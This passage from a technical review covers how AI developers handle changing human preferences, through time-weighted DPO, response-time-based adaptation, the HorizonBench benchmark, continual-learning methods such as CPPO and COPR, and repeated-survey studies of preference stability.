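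The simulated changes also resemble changes in data collection more than changes in values. Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM is like replacing every rater at once. The shift in the country data is like gradually replacing American raters with German ones, since no individual's opinion changes. The move from helpfulness to safety could represent raters coming to care more about safety, but it could equally represent new instructions like those given to InstructGPT's contractors.

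In the abrupt helpfulness-to-safety experiment, Son and colleagues also set γ using information that a developer would lack. They used γ = 1 − ln(100)/(100 − *t*_cp), where *t*_cp is the step at which they made the labels change. For a change at step 80, γ is 0.77, which reduces the weight of every pair from before the change to less than 1%. A developer would first have to detect the change, which can take the standard detectors hundreds of votes. The experiments on UltraFeedback and the country data are more realistic in this respect, since they use γ = 0.95 throughout.

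Reward accuracy measures only how a model ranks two existing answers. Nobody checked whether the answers the trained models wrote had become safer or more typical of Germany.

A judgment can become outdated within a single conversation. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) introduces DZ-TiDPO, a method that builds decay over time into preference training for multi-turn conversations. It is meant for cases such as a user who asks for one thing at the start of a conversation and wants something else by the end. NS-DPO would give all the turns of that conversation nearly the same weight because they happened on the same day.

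### In-Context Reward Adaptation

A developer who uses NS-DPO must retrain the model whenever preferences change. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* describes an alternative. The researchers train a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on the choices of many people. They then show it a few comparisons by a new person, and it predicts that person's next choice. If someone's preferences change, the developer can replace old examples with newer ones instead of retraining the network. This also avoids catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses behaviour it learned earlier when it is trained on new data.

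The simplest version of the network works as follows. For each example *l*, let φ_l be the difference between the features of the two answers, and let *z_l* be +1 or −1 depending on which one the person chose. With φ_q for the new pair, the network computes

$$s=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}z_l\,\phi_l,\qquad P(\text{choice}=+1)=\sigma\big(s^{\top}U\phi_q\big)$$

where *U* is a matrix that the network learned from other people's choices. The average *s* summarises what the person tends to choose.

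However, *s* does not grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. Suppose there is one feature, answers always differ by 1 on it, and a person gives it weight θ. With many examples, *s* approaches tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.96 for θ = 4. If *U* is right for people with a weight of 1, the network will estimate a weight of about 2.1 for someone whose weight is 4. It will then predict that this person chooses the better answer 89% of the time, when the true rate is 98%. With several features, the error can be larger for some than for others, and the network may then predict the wrong choice.

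The paper proves that for some people the predicted probabilities remain wrong however many examples the network is given, and it concludes that such adaptation is impossible from choices alone. The proof supports a narrower conclusion, because it applies only to a network that interprets *s* with one fixed matrix. With enough varied comparisons, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the person's choices would recover the weights, but it would require a separate calculation for each person.

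The proposed remedy is to record how long each choice takes. In the drift-diffusion model of decision-making, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other, and a stronger preference gets there sooner. The model implies that the difference in reward between two answers is

$$r_1-r_0=\frac12\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

where *t* is the response time in the model's units. For true differences of 1 and 4, the average choices are 0.46 and 0.96 and the average times are 0.23 and 0.12, so the formula returns 1 and 4. The network therefore receives the average choice divided by the average time. These averages require several people who share the same preferences.

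The researchers tested this on simulated choices and on data from an earlier experiment in which 42 people each made 60 to 200 choices. Each option in that experiment was a pair of foods, and participants received one item at random from the pair they chose. The networks were the one-layer version and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The table shows how often they predicted the choice correctly. "Familiar" preferences come from the same distribution as those in training, and "new" ones do not.

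| Test | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, one layer, familiar | 93.6% | 87.8% |
| Simulated, one layer, new | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2, familiar | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, GPT-2, new | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food, GPT-2, familiar, 16 examples | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food, GPT-2, new, 16 examples | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped most with new preferences, and on simulated data they somewhat worsened predictions about familiar ones. The gain on the food data was smaller with fewer examples. With four examples, accuracy on new preferences rose only from 58.1% to 60.5%.

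The new preferences in these tests belong to new people, so the experiments do not show how well the method follows one person who changes. Following one person would still require deciding how far back the examples should go, which is the sliding-window problem again. The paper acknowledges that response times may be hard to collect. They may also be hard to interpret when the options are long chatbot answers, since a slow rater may just have a lot to read. A tired rater who slows down would appear to have weaker preferences.

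This approach makes mistakes easy to undo. If a developer learns that a week of examples came from a faulty interface, they can just remove those examples from the input, whereas a model trained on them would need retraining.

### HorizonBench

The methods above learn from choices that directly express the new preference. But an assistant that talks with someone for months may see only indirect evidence, such as news of a promotion or an illness. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can infer a changed preference from such events.

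The dataset contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Each user has a hidden list of preferences, and a life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five related ones. The user mentions the event in conversation without stating the new preferences, although later conversations may express them. In September, one simulated user, a restaurant owner, wants emotional support in the form of stories. After a series of events that includes a fire at the restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a boost of confidence. The model must choose among five replies, including a three-step plan and an inspiring story. The story is included to detect whether the model relies on her outdated preference.

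The benchmark has 4,245 such questions, and in 59% of them the preference has changed. The average history is about as long as a 400-page book. Li and colleagues kept a question only if five language models all answered it wrongly without the full history, and 9.4% of the candidates passed. This filter removes questions with obvious answers, but it also means a model can easily score below the 20% expected from guessing.

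To choose a realistic rate of change, they surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants named an event they expected in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect on a scale from one to seven. Two weeks later, they rated the same preferences again. After 17.5% of the 470 events in the main analysis, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. With a threshold of two points, the figure rises to 45.7%, and with four points it falls to 6.6%. Some of the 17.5% may be noise, because the main analysis leaves out events that were delayed or cancelled, so there is no baseline for how often ratings move that much without the event. Most participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

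### Scores on changed preferences

Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%, and ten models scored below 20%. Every model was less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated one 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

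These averages are weaker evidence than they first appear that the models specifically fail to update. The models averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty is unrelated to change. The excess of outdated answers also comes almost entirely from the 981 questions that OpenAI's o3 generated, on which the models gave outdated answers 38.2% of the time. The rate was 25.7% on the questions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those from Gemini 3 Flash, which make up more than half of the benchmark.

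A smaller experiment with two newer models isolates the problem better. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the event or expressed the new preference. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user states the change.

| Material given to the model | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
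| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Cutting the history down to the relevant parts did not help, so the models' difficulty was not just in finding the evidence. Telling them about the change helped, including on the questions from Gemini 3 Flash. This result is clearer for GPT-6 Astra than for Gemini 4 Argon, because an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox made no difference to GPT-6 Astra but raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 4.6 points. Some of its 11-point gain may therefore have had another cause.

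People could usually work out the intended answer. Three annotators saw the user's profile, the old preference and the user's messages about the event, and a majority chose the intended new preference for 52 of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they were told which preference to consider and did not have to match it to a reply.

### Why recent statements are not enough

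Many assistants search past conversations for passages related to the current question. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten passages found by keyword search, Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than random selection would have. For example, a message about a fire shares few words with a request for confidence before a debate.

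Giving the model the ten most recent messages worked no better, with a score of 42.8%. A forgetting factor applied to a user's statements would have a similar problem. If the user has not mentioned the preference since the event, their latest statement about it is outdated, and discounting older statements increases its relative weight.

The alternative, inferring a new preference from the event itself, has risks that HorizonBench does not fully capture. A language model invented each event together with the preferences it changes, so the intended inference is correct by construction. Real people are less predictable, and in the survey more than four fifths of the events did not produce a change of the size that the benchmark simulates. An assistant that assumed new preferences after every promotion or illness would often be wrong. Asking the user may be safer, since a single sentence raised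 GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points.

An event may also matter only for a while. *STALE* (2026), a related benchmark, includes a user who cycles to work and later mentions a leg injury. An assistant should stop suggesting bicycle routes for now, but it has no reason to conclude that the user no longer likes cycling. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in 1,554 simulated histories of preferences. A burst of interest in a topic may be a passing need or the start of a lasting interest, so an assistant may have to treat it as tentative until there is more evidence. On questions about short-term preferences that had expired, the best system, GPT-5.5 with a written memory, scored 79.9% but relied on the outdated preference in 25.7% of cases.

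## Experiments that train reward models on one preference dataset after another

Developers usually receive human comparisons in batches, and a new batch may cover new topics, newer chatbots or a new aim such as safety. In continual learning, a model trains on these datasets in order, starting each round from the model the last round produced. Non-stationary DPO, which uses a time-weighted loss, needs all the dated comparisons together. Continual methods, by contrast, are meant for developers who cannot afford to reuse all the old data or no longer have it.

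### Catastrophic forgetting

Training only on the newest batch takes little compute, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it learned from every dataset in the same weights, and the loss on new data does not penalise changes that make it judge old examples less accurately. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, measured the effect in a reward model for summaries of Reddit posts. They trained it on 52,243 comparisons from a forum about relationships, then on 40,291 from forums on other subjects, such as books, travel and cooking. Its accuracy on held-out relationship comparisons fell from 74.4% to 69.7%, and because the held-out labels were the same both times, the whole fall is due to forgetting.

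Retraining on all the data collected so far avoids this but requires processing more data. With twelve equal monthly batches, a developer who retrains this way every month processes 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 batches in a year, compared with 12 for one who uses only new data. Privacy rules may also prevent a company from keeping old comparisons.

### Replay, penalties and separate modules

Replay means mixing a sample of old examples into each new batch. Replaying 5% of every earlier batch would raise the yearly total in the example from 12 batches to about 15. An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a small share of old data may be enough. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, each totaling about 42,000. Models trained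 on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, probably because harmlessness raters reject helpful answers to dangerous requests. With larger models, accuracy changed steeply when the mixture was almost all one kind and little in between. However, the models were trained on both kinds of data at once, so the experiment supports replay only indirectly.

A developer can also add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) minimises

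$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

where *F_i* measures how much the model's predictions on old data depend on weight *i*. Weights that matter little to the old task can move freely. A related penalty, memory aware synapses, kept the Reddit reward model's accuracy on relationship posts at 72.0%, so it prevented about half of the forgetting. It cost only 0.1 points of accuracy on the new posts. Other penalties apply to the model's outputs on chosen examples and let the weights change in any way that leaves those outputs alone.

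The remaining option is to give each dataset its own module, such as a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen network. Later training then cannot overwrite earlier modules, but the system needs a rule for choosing among them, and their number keeps growing. Meta used a simple version of this for its Llama 2 chatbots, training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims sometimes conflict (*Llama 2*, 2023). The helpfulness model correctly predicted 63.2% of helpfulness comparisons, while the safety model predicted 56.2% of them. If the safety guidelines changed, Meta could replace the safety model without retraining the helpfulness model.

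### COPR

Continual Optimal Policy Regularization (COPR), which its developers first released in 2023, combines replay with a penalty on changed outputs. Like DPO, it trains the language model directly. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, describe four steps. The first turns a rater's ranking of *J* answers into evenly spaced scores. The answer in position *j*, counting from the worst, gets *A* = (2*j* − *J* − 1)/*J*. The second step calculates a target probability for each answer:

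$$P_t^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)\,e^{A(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{t-1}(y'|x)\,e^{A(y')/\beta}}$$

Here π_{t−1} is the model before it sees the new dataset, and a smaller β gives the raters' ranking more weight. In the third step, training moves the model's relative probabilities towards the target. The fourth step uses stored examples, 1% of each earlier dataset, to pull the model back towards the targets computed when those examples were new.

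Suppose a model is equally likely to give the blunt answer and the gentle one, raters prefer the blunt one, and β is 1. The scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so the target is 73% for the blunt answer and 27% for the gentle one. DPO's loss keeps falling as the chosen answer's share approaches 100%, so it has no such stopping point. Replay makes this worse because the model trains repeatedly on the few stored examples and can overfit them.

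A later paper, also called *COPR* (2024), adjusts the strength of the penalty during training. The weight on an old dataset rises if the model moves further from that dataset's targets than it was at the start of the round, and falls if the model moves closer. The paper also raises the share of stored examples to 5%.

The benchmark has three tasks, which the model learns in order: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. An automatic judge for each task gives scores from 0 to 1. The "change on old tasks" compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the model learned it.

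| Method (Llama-7B) | Average final score | Change on old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with RLHF on all data | 0.786 | – |
| COPR | 0.774 | −0.029 |
| DPO with replay | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR, with plain replay in place of the penalty | 0.755 | −0.031 |
| COPR, with no protection for old tasks | 0.700 | −0.054 |

COPR finished ahead of DPO with replay, even though it forgot slightly more, because it learned each task better in the first place. It came close to full retraining, whose scores on the three tasks had error margins of 0.04 to 0.07. In the later *COPR*, replaying 10% of old data instead of 1% more than halved the loss on old tasks, from 0.041 to 0.019, but raised the average score only from 0.764 to 0.784. The paper nevertheless concludes that the amount of replay matters little. The order of the tasks also mattered, with losses between 0.006 and 0.049.

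In the earlier paper, one version of COPR improved slightly on old tasks, by 0.006, while another lost 0.021 and DPO with replay lost 0.026. These results are good evidence that COPR can learn several tasks in turn, but much weaker evidence that it can follow changing preferences, because the preferences in each task stay fixed. For example, what counts as a good film review stays the same when the model learns to summarise Reddit posts.

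### CPPO

CPPO adapts proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. For each answer *x* that the language model generates during training, it maximises approximately

$$a(x)\,L_{\text{PPO}}(x)-b(x)\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{new}}(x)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(x)\big)^2$$

where *a* sets how strongly the model learns from the answer and *b* how strongly it keeps its old probability of giving it. If the answer is both very probable and highly rewarded, CPPO raises both weights. If the answer is probable but poorly rewarded, or improbable but highly rewarded, the old probability is wrong, so CPPO raises *a* and lowers *b*. If probability and reward are both low, it lowers both weights, because the example may be noise.

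Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained small language models on the two sets of Reddit posts and scored their summaries with a larger reward model trained on all the comparisons. The better version of CPPO averaged 3.21 at the end, compared with 2.67 for PPO retrained on both sets and 2.50 for PPO trained on one after the other. CPPO's score on relationship posts rose by 0.16 during training on the second set. However, most of its lead existed before there was anything to forget, since CPPO already scored 3.18 and PPO 2.63 after training on the relationship posts alone. People who rated summaries of 100 posts also preferred CPPO's to PPO's, by 4.73 points to 4.37.

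### Weekly batches for Llama 2 and iterated training at Anthropic

Early industrial developers mostly kept their old preference data and retrained their reward models. In *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators supplied comparisons every week, more than 1.4 million in total, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chatbot as the reward models improved. The paper warns that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it has seen, so Meta collected comparisons of the latest chatbot's answers before each round of tuning. Meta trained the final helpfulness reward model on all the helpfulness comparisons it had collected.

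The chatbot itself still forgot some of what earlier versions had learned. In each early round, Meta generated several answers to every prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and trained the next version on those answers. Version 3 learned only from version 2's answers, and it was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, which is a form of replay. The company reports that this solved the problem but gives no figures.

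Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a procedure they called iterated online RLHF. They trained the best chatbot they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, and mixed the new comparisons with the existing ones. They trained new reward models and chatbots on the mixture, then repeated the process. Reinforcement learning tends to make a chatbot's answers more alike, so the team deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons varied.

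The final reward model's accuracy was 74% on comparisons of answers from the early models, 70% on answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% on answers from the chatbots trained by reinforcement learning. Better answers are harder to tell apart. To check that the gains came from the newer data and not just from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained one chatbot on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on the same number, split equally among all three kinds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot.

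### New outputs or changed judgments

Both companies updated their reward models because of policy shift, meaning that the language model had begun to produce answers that the reward model had not seen in training. The old labels were still correct, but the reward model lacked examples of the new kind. A developer may also need an update because people now judge the same answers differently, which makes some of the old labels wrong. A method that preserves those labels also preserves their errors. Re-labelling old pairs after a drift alarm helps show which kind of update is needed.

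*HPSv3++* (2026) is a recent update of this kind for a reward model that scores images. The earlier model, HPSv3, had learned mainly from images by older generators and ranked those of newer ones poorly. The researchers collected 212,000 new comparisons of images by a recent generator, Qwen-Image. To protect what the model already knew, they used gradient projection. At every step, they calculated the weight change *g*_new that the new data called for and the change *g*_ref that a batch of old data called for. If the two pointed in conflicting directions, they removed the conflicting part:

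$$g_{\text{proj}}=g_{\text{new}}-\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

This stage raised accuracy on the new images from 67.2% to 74.7% for visual quality and from 67.4% to 79.8% for faithfulness to the prompt. Accuracy on the older test set fell only from 77.6% to 76.5%. The paper does not compare the method with ordinary training on the new data, so we cannot tell how much of the old accuracy the projection preserved. The method also requires access to the old dataset of 285,000 pairs throughout. A second stage, which added unlabelled images from several generators, raised accuracy to 79.1% for visual quality, 88.1% for faithfulness and 86.7% on the older test set.

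The researchers discarded a new human label whenever both HPSv3 and a separate AI judge disagreed with it, which removed about 31% of the comparisons. This filter is a sensible way to catch careless mistakes if the reward model needs updating only because the images are new, but it would have deleted much of the evidence of any change in people's taste in images.

Zhang, Gui and colleagues also let the model label new data itself. They first trained COPR, along with a component that scores answers, on comparisons from six Reddit topics. They then used the component's scores instead of human labels for the next six topics. After a last round with human labels, the final average was 0.902, compared with 0.897 when people had labelled everything. Self-labelling may save a lot of money on new topics, but it cannot reveal a change in people's preferences, because the new labels come from the old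 preferences.

### Sequential DPO on four pairs of objectives

The most detailed study of how later training affects earlier preferences is *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), by Bhandari, Fay and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with DPO on one objective and then on another. They did this in both orders on four datasets with two objectives each, for a total of eight runs. The training adjusted only an adapter, about 1% of the model's weights.

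After each stage, they tested the model on held-out pairs from both objectives. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs for which training had raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. A score of 50% therefore means no overall change. Averages can hide opposite changes in individual pairs, so they also calculated each pair's margin, which is the chosen answer's log probability per token (word or piece of a word) minus the rejected answer's. The last column shows how many pairs from the first objective had a larger margin after the second stage than before it.

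| Dataset | Order of objectives | First objective, after stage 1 | First objective, after stage 2 | Pairs with a larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 39.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Detailed, coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, detailed | 66.0% | 57.0% | 43.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 71.8% |
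| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 51.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Follows instructions, honest | 85.1% | 87.8% | 80.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honest, follows instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 78.3% |

Forgetting was clearest in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Training for harmlessness alone lowered the helpfulness score to 38.1%, so the two objectives conflicted even without sequential training. The score for the first objective still stayed above 50% in both training orders, so the forgetting was partial.

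In HelpSteer2, when training for coherence followed training for detail, accuracy on detail fell by six points although 61% of the pairs gained margin. Many pairs improved a little, while others fell below their level in the original model. Accuracy and margin also treat the length of answers differently, which matters when one objective is detail. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the model learned harmlessness very strongly and retained it after training for helpfulness. When helpfulness came first, accuracy on it fell by ten points after training for harmlessness, while the average margin relative to the original model doubled. A developer who looked only at that average would have reported an improvement.

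On UltraFeedback, later training improved performance on the earlier objective (positive transfer). Training for honesty alone had already raised the instruction-following score to 85.8%, slightly higher than training on instructions did. The objectives were so similar that training on one caused little forgetting of the other.

Bhandari and colleagues also sorted pairs by how confident the model was after the first stage. When harmlessness followed helpfulness in HH-RLHF, the most confident quarter lost the most margin and the least confident quarter lost none. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since pairs with unusually high margins tend to have lower ones when measured again. Regression to the mean cannot explain the result on UltraFeedback, where the most confident pairs gained the most margin.

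Bhandari and colleagues then tested whether the second objective directly conflicts with the first. In all eight runs, the gradients for the two objectives were almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, where −1 would mean exact opposition. They take this as suggestive evidence that forgetting has less direct causes, such as the model no longer being trained on the old kind of data. The evidence is rather weak, because gradients from small batches are noisy and noise pulls the cosine towards zero even if two objectives conflict on average. The four datasets also differ in size, training time and how clear-cut their labels are, and every run used the same random seed. The study therefore shows that forgetting varies a great deal, but not how much of the variation is due to compatibility between objectives.

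### Why on-policy reinforcement learning forgets less

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has just generated. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers from elsewhere. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

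The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning keeps the distance small because it mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives, while imitation can pull the model towards any answers in the training data.

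The small network had to classify pictures of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even picture, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the set closest to what the network already did, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. How far training moves the network from its earlier behavior therefore matters for forgetting, and reinforcement learning is one way to limit that movement.

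Shenfeld and colleagues also tested SimPO, a method related to DPO that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, and it forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that sequential DPO may forget more than reinforcement learning with an updated reward model would. The reward model itself has no such protection against forgetting, because it learns from fixed human labels. The study measured abilities such as coding and common-sense reasoning, and it is an open question whether preferences behave the same way. If people have reversed a preference, staying close to the old model could be a disadvantage.

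### Benchmarks that treat every change as forgetting

The usual measure of forgetting, which both COPR papers use, is backward transfer:

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(a_{k,j}-a_{j,j}\right)$$

Here *a_{k,j}* is the score on task *j* after training on dataset *k*. The test for task *j* stays the same, so the measure assumes that raters still hold their original judgments. Suppose raters have since reversed 20% of their old choices. A model that predicted all the old choices correctly and then learned exactly those reversals would drop from 100% to 80% on the old test, for a backward transfer of −0.20. If the model learned none of the reversals, its backward transfer would be zero. On a test of current preferences, however, the updated model would score 100% and the unchanged one 80%.

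The same assumption is built into some of the methods. In the COPR example, the first dataset moved the model to 73% for the blunt answer. If a second dataset contains the same pair with the ranking reversed, the new target is calculated from those odds and comes out at exactly 50:50. Training on any stored copy of the old comparison then moves the model back towards 73%. The model could therefore still favour the blunt answer even after raters have completely reversed their preference.

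Zhang, Lei and colleagues introduce CPPO with the example of COVID-19, during which government policies and public attitudes changed. Yet their derivation assumes that the updated reward model gives answers to old prompts about the same scores as before. That is reasonable for posts about relationships and cooking, but it excludes cases like the pandemic, where the preferred answer to an old prompt can change. Bhandari and colleagues found no pair with exactly reversed labels in any of their datasets, so those datasets do not test whether a reward model can revise old preferences either.

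A test of selective forgetting would need old pairs with both their original and new labels, sorted into three groups. The model should change its answer on pairs where raters have revised their judgment and keep it on pairs where they have not. It should also keep its old answer on the third group, where labels changed because raters were tired or instructions were faulty, even though the newest data contradict that answer.

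The training data should include only some of the revised pairs, so that the test shows whether the model applies a revision to similar cases but not to unrelated ones. The three groups should be scored separately. If only a fifth of the pairs belong in the first group, a model that never updates would still get 80% on a combined score. Simulated data would be an inexpensive way to start. With real raters, sorting the pairs requires asking the same people the same questions often enough to tell a revision from an inconsistent answer.

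## Studies that ask the same people the same question again

A rater who reverses an old judgment may have changed their mind or may just be inconsistent. Researchers cannot tell which from a single reversal, so they ask the same people the same questions several times. This rules out turnover among raters as an explanation for changes in the answers, but it is much harder to tell how many of those changes are more than noise.

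### The kidney-allocation study

In a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, years of life gained, dependents and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the results cover the 404 who completed at least three of the five sessions, including 132 who completed all five.

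Response stability is the share of times that a participant gave their more frequent answer to a repeated comparison:

$$RS=\frac{\text{times the participant chose their more frequent answer}}{\text{times the comparison appeared}}$$

Someone who chooses patient A 8 of the 10 times they see the same comparison has a response stability of 0.8, meaning they depart from their usual answer 20% of the time. The average departure rate ranged from 6% to 20% across the six comparisons. It was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

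Those percentages are closer to random answering than they look. A participant who saw a question six times and tossed a coin each time would depart from their "usual" answer only 34% of the time on average, because the usual answer is whichever one came up more often.

Response stability also ignores the order of the answers. Someone who chooses A for four sessions and then switches permanently to B in the fifth scores 0.8, the same as someone who leans towards A but picks B at random a fifth of the time. The measure also combines disagreements between sessions, which might be changes of mind, with disagreements within a single 22-minute session, which almost certainly are not.

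Carelessness alone probably does not explain the inconsistency. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants answered similar questions about who should get a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the paper's two studies, they gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% of the time on controversial cases. A window also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so probably few of the reversals were slips.

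Keswani and colleagues found that people were less consistent on comparisons that were difficult for them, and they argue that the instability is therefore more than random noise. This is weak support, because they measured difficulty by how close a participant's Bradley-Terry scores for the two patients were. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversals are more likely when two scores are close, so a person with fixed scores would show the same pattern.

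### Model stability and the four groups

Model stability is meant to capture changes in how a participant decides. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the participant's 60 choices. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons and calculated

$$MS=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *p*_obs is the share of comparisons on which the models agree and *p*_exp is the share expected by chance. If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance agreement is 50%, model stability is 0.70.

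Sixty choices give only rough estimates of eight weights, so two models would differ somewhat even if the participant's priorities had stayed the same. That error should not grow with the time between sessions, so the drop in agreement over longer gaps is better evidence of real change than the overall level of agreement. However, the correlation between gap length and agreement was only −0.12.

The researchers split participants at the median on each measure, so half of them count as "unstable" no matter how stable they are in absolute terms. They also used entropy to measure how evenly each person's choices drew on the eight features. Entropy is 0 if one feature decides everything and 2.08 if all eight count equally.

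| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features, with growing reliance on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same narrowing, from a broader start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout, with little change in their weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most features, with large changes in their weights |

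Keswani and colleagues infer that people in the two groups with stable answers simplified their decisions over time. They infer that the third group hardly changed its priorities and gave inconsistent answers because it was balancing many considerations. The last group may have treated each case separately or answered partly at random, and it spent less time on each comparison than the third group.

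Random answering would explain the last group's pattern well, since a model fitted to random choices spreads its weights over many features and changes from one session to the next. The paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and this group's shift in weights, but the shift is a running total of squared changes, so it would rise with every session for anyone.

The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry neural network on 80% of each participant's choices and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. For a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points, but this model made more errors in every group.

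The 16-point gap could arise without any change in values. If a person gives their less usual answer a fifth of the time, even a perfect model of their preferences will be wrong that often. The researchers also trained the network on one session and tested it on later ones. This test is more informative because constant noise would keep the error rate the same across sessions. In the least stable group, errors increased with the time since training in three of four tests. The way these people chose did change, but growing carelessness could explain this as well as changing priorities could.

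### Fatigue or a settled view

The simplification in the first two groups has two possible explanations. Participants may have grown tired and looked only at the years of life gained to get through 60 comparisons, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide to what they value. Or they may have worked out what matters to them by making choices, so that their later answers express a more settled view. A forgetting factor, which favours recent answers, would make a learner's estimates of their values better in the second case and worse in the first.

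Tiredness and a settled view both fit the choices, but timing could help to separate them. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, long enough for most tiredness to pass. If tiredness was the cause, participants should use more features at the start of each session than at the end. A settled view should carry over from one session to the next, although boredom with the whole study might too.

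Participants who completed all five sessions scored how much each feature had influenced them. The two groups with stable answers had the largest gap between these scores and the features' importance in their choices, apparently because people in those groups reported being influenced by more features than they had used. This fits better with people taking a shortcut than with their having carefully decided that the other features do not matter. The evidence is weak, though, because people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately.

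### An anchor idea for 63 scientists

An anchor item is a question that researchers repeat unchanged to measure how the answers change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used one to test whether an AI system had improved or its judges had just become more generous. In two rounds, 63 researchers at Duke University each rated six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a recent paper in their field. The idea from the paper was the anchor and stayed the same. The median gap between rounds was 23 days.

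The reliability of the anchor's overall rating was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first rating exactly. The typical error in a single rating was about 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A change between two ratings includes the error in both, so it must exceed 1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points for us to be 95% confident that an individual's view has changed, and few changes of mind about a research idea are that large.

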